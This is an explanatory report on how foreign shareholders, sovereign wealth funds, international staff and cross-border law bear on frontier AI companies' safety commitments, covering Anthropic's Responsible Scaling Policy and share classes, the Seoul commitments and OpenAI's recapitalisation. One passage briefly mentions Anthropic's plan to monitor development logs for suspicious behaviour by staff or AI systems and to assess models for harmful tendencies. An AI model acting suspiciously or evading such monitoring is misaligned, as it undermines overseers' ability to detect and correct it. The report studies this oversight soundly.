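# How foreign ownership, international staff and multi-country operation affect safety commitments at AI companies

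## The companies, their owners and what counts as a safety commitment

Frontier AI companies develop general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Most have their headquarters in the United States or China, but they take money from foreign investors, hire researchers from many countries and sell in markets with different laws. These companies have also made safety commitments, which are stated promises to test their models for dangers, limit those dangers or report them. The question is whether a company's international ties weaken these promises or make them harder to abandon.

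Foreign involvement could plausibly weaken or strengthen a company's safety commitments. It could weaken them because a shareholder on another continent may want a return and care little about promises made to someone else's public, and a company that answers to several regulators may promise only what all of them require. It could strengthen them because every additional party can object when the company breaks its word: a regulator can impose a fine, a co-owner can vote no, and an engineer can resign and join a laboratory elsewhere. Both arguments depend surprisingly little on nationality and much more on whether the outside party has power over the decision and would use it in favour of caution. A foreign fund that has a veto and wants quick releases weakens a promise, while a foreign regulator that owns no shares may entrench it, making it costly or legally difficult to withdraw.

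Few studies test the question directly. Perhaps two dozen companies are relevant, and their owners, staff, products and rivals change at the same time, so a weakened commitment rarely has a single visible cause. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from company policies, regulatory filings, comparisons between firms and the record of older industries. Causal claims based on this evidence are inferences, and some are fairly speculative.

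### Four kinds of internationalisation

A company's ownership, leadership, staff and legal duties can each span more than one country, even if the others don't.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has foreign owners. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment site's reconstruction of the company's finances, names the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix as investors. This evidence is second-hand, but the claim no longer depends on it because Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, and investors in many countries can now buy them. The foreign owners have not acquired control. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three.

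Lawyers distinguish control rights, which are powers to vote, appoint directors, veto decisions or see confidential information, from a claim on profits. The distinction matters most for sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds such as the Qatar Investment Authority or Abu Dhabi's MGX. Such a fund may hold a large stake with no control rights, or a small stake with a seat at board meetings.

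Alphabet, an American company, owns all of Google DeepMind, but Demis Hassabis, a Briton, runs it from London. Meta is under American control because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, but it recruits researchers from all over the world and opened an AI research laboratory in Paris in 2015. A company can also have legal duties abroad without foreign owners or staff. Amazon would fall under the EU AI Act even if all its shareholders, directors and engineers were American, because it sells its models to customers in Europe.

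It helps to keep the four kinds of foreign tie separate because evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another. US export law, for example, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), with an exception for permanent residents. A company with no foreign owner or foreign office may therefore need a licence before it shows a controlled file to one of its own engineers, while a sovereign wealth fund that owns a tenth of the company doesn't raise this issue if it never sees the file.

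How people judge these ties also depends on how they view AI development. National security framing means treating it chiefly as a contest between states or as a secret to be protected. People who view it this way see a foreign shareholder or researcher who might have objected to a broken promise as a possible source of leaks.

### What a safety framework contains

Companies make their most detailed safety commitments in safety frameworks, published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025 and identifies nine recurring elements. Companies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. They describe how they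 will protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), what safeguards they will put on released models, and under what conditions they would halt a release or stop development. They also state how thoroughly and how often they will test, who oversees the work, and how they will update the policy. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, but only eight give conditions for halting development.

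Anthropic has declared that one of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), on AI systems that automate AI research, has been crossed. The threshold can be reached in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. The acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress, measured against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

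Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, which a developer moving at double speed would have to achieve in one year.

Anthropic's response has two tiers. The first covers what the company plans to do itself. It plans to log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will also fund unconventional security research, assess its models for harmful tendencies, and publish Risk Reports on all of this, which at least one disinterested outside expert will review. The second tier recommends measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to withstand the best-resourced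 attackers. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but the promise no longer applies once it stops believing that it has a significant lead.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a filing of 10 November to the US securities regulator in which the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report on a model's tests that accompanies its release), Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. But the trigger was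 the company's forecast about itself, and an outsider without its internal data would have had trouble disputing it in either direction.

Laws against sharing information across borders can limit this kind of access. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its published Risk Reports for several reasons, including export controls and national security restrictions, but it will disclose that each redaction exists. It is to give outside reviewers a much fuller version, removing only what it must to obey legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights. That exception could exclude a lot of material if the reviewer is in another country.

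### Voluntary, contractual and statutory commitments

Anthropic's policy is voluntary, as the company says in announcing its third version (Anthropic, 2026), and so is OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework. Voluntary commitments depend on reputation and on whatever internal procedure the company has set up for changing them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI began revising its framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. The revision came with new monitoring that requires about 20% additional computing, so revising a framework does not necessarily weaken it, but a company that can tighten its own rules in a month could also loosen them that quickly.

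A contractual commitment gives a particular person or organisation the right to enforce it. Anthropic promises in its policy that if it ever offers staff an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not stop them from raising safety concerns. That promise is voluntary while it appears only in the policy, but once it is in a signed agreement, a former employee could presumably rely on it even if Anthropic later rewrote the policy. Investors, customers and governments can also obtain contractual promises, and the terms are often confidential.

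California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is an unusual source of statutory commitments because the legislature left much of their content to the companies. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, voluntary company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

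A law that binds a company to its own safety document also gives the company a reason to choose that document carefully. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy outside them, on the grounds that a policy about catastrophic risk should not have to cover every legal obligation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Zvi, reproduces a criticism from Nathan Calvin, who calls the compliance document a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic could be right about its motive and Calvin about the effect. Anyone assessing a commitment needs to know which text a regulator could enforce, since it may not be the one the company advertises.

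### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The broadest international set of voluntary promises dates from 21 May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025, to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level.

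More organisations had signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) by its last update in February 2025. METR counts four additions, and comparing the original list with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows which organisations they are.

| Home country | Signatories in May 2024 | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
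| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Home country here means the country where the company or its parent is based. Even this was misreported at the time, when Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed Cohere, a Toronto company, among the European ones. The home country matters because, under the commitments, companies were to take their home governments' views into account, as appropriate, when setting thresholds. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes a further clause under which companies should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body". The drafters seem to have assumed that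 each company has one home country. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and a parent company in California, arguably has two, and the commitments don't specify whether both governments should receive the sensitive details.

The Seoul text was voluntary and contained no penalty. By December 2025, well after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework.

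### What is promised, whether it is kept, how hard it is to withdraw

A safety commitment can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so it helps to ask separately what the company has promised, whether it keeps the promise, and how hard the promise would be to withdraw.

Lapses in keeping safety promises range from trivial to serious. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reproduces a self-review from October 2024, in which it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. A more consequential case involved a cross-border promise. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul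 Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide access.

A company can also do more for safety than it has promised. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. A voluntary delay like this may well reduce risk, but it does not bind the company in future. In the same announcement, Amodei called for legislation that would let regulators block training or release.

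How easily a company can withdraw a safety commitment depends on its amendment procedure. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's power to appoint most of the board is therefore an indirect safeguard, but all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders could together dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control rights. Such an alliance could form without any foreign founders or employees.

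A single event can improve the answer to one of these questions and worsen the answer to another. Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise, as worded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise but introduced the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and the first provisions for having outsiders review them. Anthropic now promised less, but outsiders could better check whether it kept its promises. Its compliance record might also improve, because a looser promise is easier to keep.

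The change made little difference to how hard it was to withdraw from the commitment. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who gave his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that readers had seen the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always been free to revise it. Anthropic said it made the revision because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

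## What foreign shareholders can and cannot change

Executives and directors decide whether to delay a model or rewrite a safety framework, so a shareholder who wants a different decision has to influence them. Shareholders can do this through company law or private bargaining. For a foreign fund with a small stake, private bargaining probably matters more.

### How a shareholder could reach a safety decision

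Voting is the most familiar way for shareholders to influence safety policy, and probably the least useful. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers and charter changes, but they don't vote on whether a model is safe to release. An investor who objects to a safety policy, or to the lack of one, would have to help replace the directors responsible, and a minority investor would need other shareholders' support to do that.

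A board seat gives a shareholder much more influence, because directors see confidential plans and, at Anthropic, approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. A large investment doesn't reliably secure a seat. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026), Spark Capital is the only venture firm known to have a director at Anthropic, and it first invested $75 million in 2023, when the company was worth about $5 billion. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, has invested more than $4.5 billion since 2025 and has no known seat. Spark presumably had more bargaining power because it invested early.

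Investors in private companies often also negotiate vetoes, typically over a sale of the company, a new class of shares that ranks ahead of theirs, or a charter change that harms them. These vetoes protect the investors' financial interests and rarely cover safety, although an investor who can block new shares could in principle use that power to bargain over anything, including safety. The vetoes usually end when the company goes public, because the special shares that carry them convert into ordinary shares.

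Investors' information rights also tend to end when a company lists. Before then, a large investor may receive budgets and accounts that the public doesn't see, and sometimes sends an observer who can speak but not vote at board meetings. After listing, US rules against selective disclosure discourage the company from telling one shareholder material facts that it withholds from others. A fund that wanted to know the results of a dangerous-capability test would then mostly have to rely on the published report.

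Shareholders in some AI companies can also sue directors for neglecting the public interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can enforce that duty in court, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at $97.17. At that price, about 20,600 shares would have been enough. A sovereign fund with a stake that large could therefore sue, arguing that the board had neglected safety. It would probably lose, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not plainly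 unreasonable.

Investors can also refuse to provide more money, and this threat has a precedent. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, and that two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The investors had no vote, and it is unclear how much they contributed to the reversal, because the staff, who held valuable equity, were also pressing for it. Still, the case shows that a board can have full legal authority and be unable to use it.

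Finally, a shareholder may do other business with the company. GIC formed a partnership with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management in August 2026 to build data centres. Abu Dhabi's MGX was a founding backer of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. A fund that also helps build a company's data centres has more influence than its shareholding alone would give it, because a company whose shares are in demand can replace an investor within weeks but needs far longer to replace a half-built data centre.

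A minority sovereign fund normally has a claim on profits, the votes attached to its shares, some private information before a listing, and the freedom to invest again or not. It usually has no director and no veto over company policy, and US rules on foreign investment give it reasons not to ask for them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control over AI as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, with accountability if they fail to act. A passive fund does not meet any of these conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that investors can price risk but more often reward speed. If that is right, any influence such a fund has would tend to favour earlier releases.

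### The known foreign holdings

Companies announce who has invested more readily than how much each investor owns, and even their lists of investors can be incomplete. GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025) names the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), GIC and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the significant investors in Anthropic's September 2025 round. The equivalent announcement for the $65 billion round of May 2026 (GIC, 2026) names GIC, MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor. It doesn't name QIA, but Zawya reports that QIA took part in that round and the one before it.

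Anthropic's prospectus adds little about foreign funds. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus discloses only Amazon and Alphabet as significant outside shareholders, because it doesn't individually name investors with less than 5% unless they are selling. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) lists SoftBank and MGX among OpenAI's investors. The figures for SoftBank and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, come from the companies' own announcements. Elon Musk's xAI named QIA and MGX as investors when it raised $20 billion in January 2026. SpaceX acquired xAI a month later, and the two funds' xAI shares would have become SpaceX shares.

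| Company | Foreign investor | Investor's home country | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC | Singapore | About 1%, from an unnamed source |
| Anthropic | Temasek | Singapore | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | MGX | United Arab Emirates | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Canada | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | Japan | About 11% at the end of 2025 |
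| OpenAI | MGX | United Arab Emirates | Undisclosed |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Undisclosed |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | MGX | United Arab Emirates | Undisclosed |
| Mistral | ASML | Netherlands | About 11% in September 2025 |
| Mistral | Nvidia and several venture firms | United States | Undisclosed |

The two largest stakes here are each about 11%, and neither belongs to a sovereign wealth fund. ASML's stake came with a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which is more access than any of the Gulf or Singaporean funds is publicly known to have obtained at Anthropic. Because Mistral is French, its American venture investors are also foreign shareholders.

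Foreign ownership of Anthropic will become harder to trace. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the offering was open to the public in the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and parts of Europe. Most of those buyers will never appear in a filing by name, and few will have any contact with the company.

### Funds that own several rivals

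MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and QIA in Anthropic and xAI. American investors also back competing AI companies. The Business Times reports that Sequoia Capital, an early backer of OpenAI, has put $3 billion into Anthropic. Economists call owning stakes in competitors common ownership. When one company takes business from another, an investor who owns part of both gains on one stake but loses on the other, and so has less reason to want them to compete hard.

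How far this changes a company's behaviour depends on whether its managers listen to that investor. O'Brien and Salop, in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), proposed a formula for it. Suppose that managers of company A care about their own profit plus some fraction *w* of the profit of a rival, B. For each shareholder, let *c* be their share of control over A, *a* their share of A's profits and *b* their share of B's profits. Then, adding up over all shareholders,

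*w* = (sum of *c* × *b*) ÷ (sum of *c* × *a*).

For example, a company's founders might have half the control and a tenth of the profits, and own nothing in the rival. A fund might have 1% of the company's control, 1% of its profits and 1% of the rival's profits, with all other shareholders too small to count. The numerator is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the denominator is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.0001 = 0.0501, and *w* is about 0.002. The managers would treat a dollar of the rival's profit as worth a fifth of a cent. Without the founders, the fund would be the only shareholder large enough to count, and *w* would rise to 1, as if the two companies had merged. A small overlapping stake that has almost no effect in a founder-controlled company can thus matter a good deal in one with scattered owners.

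The evidence from other industries is mixed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), estimated that common ownership raised US airline fares by 3% to 7%, but later researchers of the industry disputed the result. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI safety, and the theory doesn't settle whether common ownership would help or harm it. Weaker competition could reduce the pressure to release a model before testing is complete. An investor in several laboratories would also suffer if an accident at one turned the public against all of them. But the same investor could put its next investment into a faster company instead of a cautious one, and a company that worries less about rivals might also care less about being seen as the safe one.

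Although Alphabet is American, it is a clearer example than any sovereign fund of how a stake can change the shareholder's own incentives. It competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind and owned around 13.7% of Anthropic's shares after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable. It has no general voting rights at Anthropic, but its incentives still change because its shareholders receive nearly 14 cents of every dollar Anthropic earns, including dollars Anthropic wins from Google.

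### How Anthropic's share classes divide power

Anthropic's listed share structure separates economic rights from control more thoroughly than most. Its prospectus describes five classes of share. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. Amazon and Alphabet hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but generally no vote. The other three classes have no economic value and exist only for control. One Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, and one Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote on a limited set of matters. As Zvi reads the filing, employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

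On ordinary shareholder matters, the Class F share always has 50.1% of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. All Class A shares together have the other 49.9%. A fund's percentage of the total vote is therefore about half its percentage of Class A, so a fund with 2% of Class A has about 1% of the total vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces prospectus figures that show the same ratio, with each co-founder personally having about 3.2% of Class A and 1.6% of the total vote.

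This limits the influence of the undisclosed funds. US securities rules require a prospectus to name anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so a sovereign fund that isn't named presumably has less than that, and less than 2.5% of the votes. For GIC, the reported holdings imply that the company has about 7.5 billion Class A and 5.6 billion Class N shares. If GIC's shares are all Class A, a 1% stake in the company would be roughly 1.7% of that class and about 0.9% of the total vote.

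Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share and a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei doesn't control the share alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the way the Class A holders voted, subject to a quorum. A fund with 2% of Class A normally has 1% of the total vote, but in a deadlock it also gets 2% of the founders' 50.1%, which doubles its weight to 2%. Outside shareholders matter most when the founders are divided, which may well be when a safety decision is most contentious.

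The Class F share can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The Class A holders would then decide general questions and elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't appoint. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. An outside coalition would need more than one annual election to replace all the directors elected by Class A holders, and the Trust could still elect the majority of the board.

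These rules protect safety decisions from a fairly specific danger, which is that shareholders could vote out the board for delaying a profitable model. No group of investors, foreign or American, can do that, and no government can buy enough Class A shares on the market to do it either. Anthropic also warned buyers in its filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, that the structure may lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Because of that warning, shareholders will find it hard to claim later that a costly delay surprised them.

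Under the same rules, if the founders wanted to loosen the company's safety framework, no outside shareholder could outvote them, not even one who had bought shares because of the framework. The check on the founders is the Trust, which acts only through the directors it appoints. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Zvi thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to help build their successors. The founders therefore have a commercial reason to hurry that doesn't come from their shareholders.

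Accounts of whether shareholders can get rid of the Trust have differed over the years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who had worked on the design, described a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees and said the required supermajority would grow over time. A critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the threshold or the other details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reading the company's charter to mean that Anthropic couldn't disempower the holder of the Class T stock as long as that stock existed. The writer said this reading "seems crazy". In June 2026,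 Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

Under that arrangement, foreign funds could have supplied some of the votes to abolish the Trust. They still could, but dissolving it now also requires the agreement of all seven co-founders, so any one of them could block it. The listing seems to have shifted power over the Trust from outside investors to the founders.

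### The argument over Gulf money

Anthropic has not always accepted Gulf investors. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic, citing national security, had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the stake in the company that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling. The refusal covered only Saudi Arabia, and the largest buyer was a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, which paid about $500 million. That money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic gained no capital from the Emirati purchase and had no reason to depend on it.

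In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. "We gain a very large benefit from having access to this capital," he wrote (also quoted in The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*). He accepted that the investment would enrich "dictators" and give them "some soft power" over the company. According to Wired, he was describing the mildest form of the threat to withhold money. An investor who might join the next funding round doesn't have to threaten anything, because the company knows it could lose the investment by refusing the investor's other requests and may find them harder to refuse.

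Two months later QIA joined the $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. QIA confirmed the investment but did not disclose the amount (Maceda, *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*). Its reported motives were commercial. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for business and coding, and saw language models as infrastructure comparable to mobile networks (*Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round*, 2025). MGX followed in February 2026 and invested again in May.

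Critics mainly object that MGX's investment is inconsistent with Anthropic's stated views on authoritarian governments. In the month of MGX's second investment, Anthropic argued in a policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of such governments in AI. The Intercept contrasts this with the record of the United Arab Emirates, which bans political parties and punishes dissent, and notes that MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security chief. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment suggests Anthropic's position is more cynical than sincere. The Intercept also infers from internet records that MGX and its affiliate G42 have set up their systems so that staff can use Claude, but this is weak evidence of anything beyond an ordinary customer relationship.

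Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, so the memo is the main source for its reasoning. Amodei argued that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because a government with the chips on its soil could use them for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. A purely financial investor, he argued, would get a return and little else. He wrote that if investors asked for more, the company should refuse and see how much it could still raise.

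Amodei's distinction answers the claim that Abu Dhabi controls Anthropic, but The Intercept doesn't make that claim. It says that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited. The distinction doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency, which Amodei dismissed in the memo as a communications problem. The more worrying possibility for safety commitments is that a company that relaxes one principle because the capital is too useful to refuse might relax another for the same reason. The Intercept reports no case in which a Gulf fund asked Anthropic to change a test, a threshold or a release date, but such a request could easily stay private, and soft power can work without one.

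### How much Anthropic depends on its investors

Investors have this kind of soft power only over a company that needs more of their money. At first sight, the figures in Anthropic's prospectus suggest that it doesn't need much more. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, only $9.4 billion more than these reserves. The offering then brought in about $79 billion for the company, and a private placement with technology companies added $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Together with the June reserves, that makes roughly $237 billion, ignoring what Anthropic earned and spent in between.

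GIC's total investment of $4.5 billion is about 3% of the June reserves. If GIC had refused to invest, Anthropic could almost certainly have found the money elsewhere. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) cites a Reuters report that investors asked for several times as many shares as were on offer.

Anthropic has promised to spend more than even its enlarged reserves would cover. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that Zvi reproduces, counted around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Zvi estimates its total compute commitments at about $800 billion, and the enlarged reserves would cover only about 30% of that.

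Most of the rest would have to come from customers. Khaleej Times puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October. That is more than the yearly average of the Wall Street Journal's total, though the revenue must also cover staff and other expenses. If sales keep growing, the company can pay its suppliers without help from any fund. If sales stall, it will still owe the money, and holding back a model that customers were waiting for would be expensive. That pressure comes from the contracts and would exist even if every shareholder were American.

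A fair amount of the leverage over Anthropic comes from suppliers who are also shareholders. According to the Wall Street Journal, Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times notes that both companies also resell Claude and compete with it. Neither has general voting rights at Anthropic, but a dispute with either would threaten the company's computing power, sales and funding. No sovereign fund has a comparable position, although GIC's data-centre partnership is a small step towards one.

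The concession about soft power in Amodei's 2025 memo was probably more accurate when he wrote it than after the listing. In mid-2025 Anthropic couldn't count on a stock market listing on this scale, and its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. It can now raise money by selling Class A shares to public investors, who have no private access to the chief executive. It still has to care about its share price, which falls when investors lose patience with AI companies and determines what its founders' and employees' holdings are worth.

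### OpenAI after its recapitalisation

OpenAI deals with the same problem through a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and gave investors ordinary equity in place of claims on a capped profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time, whatever the size of its stake. SoftBank and MGX bought their shares on those terms.

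OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charitable assets in those states, not to object, and it gave safety undertakings in return. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the main ones on 28 October 2025. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but may observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

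On paper, OpenAI's structure protects safety decisions from investors better than Anthropic's does. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit in every decision, including those about safety, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests when safety is at issue. OpenAI also made its promises to public officials, who can take it to court without owning shares, while Anthropic's Trust has no such official to enforce it. But the people who apply OpenAI's rules were mostly supervising themselves when the recapitalisation closed, because every member of the Foundation's board except the safety committee's chair was also a director of the company.

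The undertakings may also change. Fortune quotes a critic who expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. That would give foreign investors influence that the voting rules don't address. A fund in Doha or Tokyo can't vote to weaken the Safety and Security Committee, but it can offer less for the shares while the committee can halt a release. OpenAI could then cite the lower price to the two attorneys general as a reason to change the terms.

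## Conditions attached when ownership crosses a border

OpenAI gave its safety undertakings because it needed two attorneys general to allow its recapitalisation. An international takeover or investment can create similar leverage. Until the deal closes, the seller can walk away and a government may be able to block the deal, so either can ask for a promise about safety. Afterwards, the seller has usually lost that power, and the promise will last only if someone else can enforce it.

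Most of the conditions that governments attach to such deals concern security, which is easy to confuse with safety. Security conditions, such as a ban on Chinese hardware in a data centre, keep technology, data or equipment away from the wrong people. Safety conditions restrict what a model can do, or what its owner may do with it, whoever the owner is. The two overlap, since a company that lets thieves copy a dangerous model's weights has failed at both. But a secure data centre can still run a model that helps its authorised users build weapons.

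### Google's purchase of DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, the safety terms came from DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, says in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website that Google's offer wasn't the best financially. He believes DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board, though he didn't know the details of the negotiations. If he is right, the founders accepted a lower price partly to get the board, so they presumably expected it to matter.

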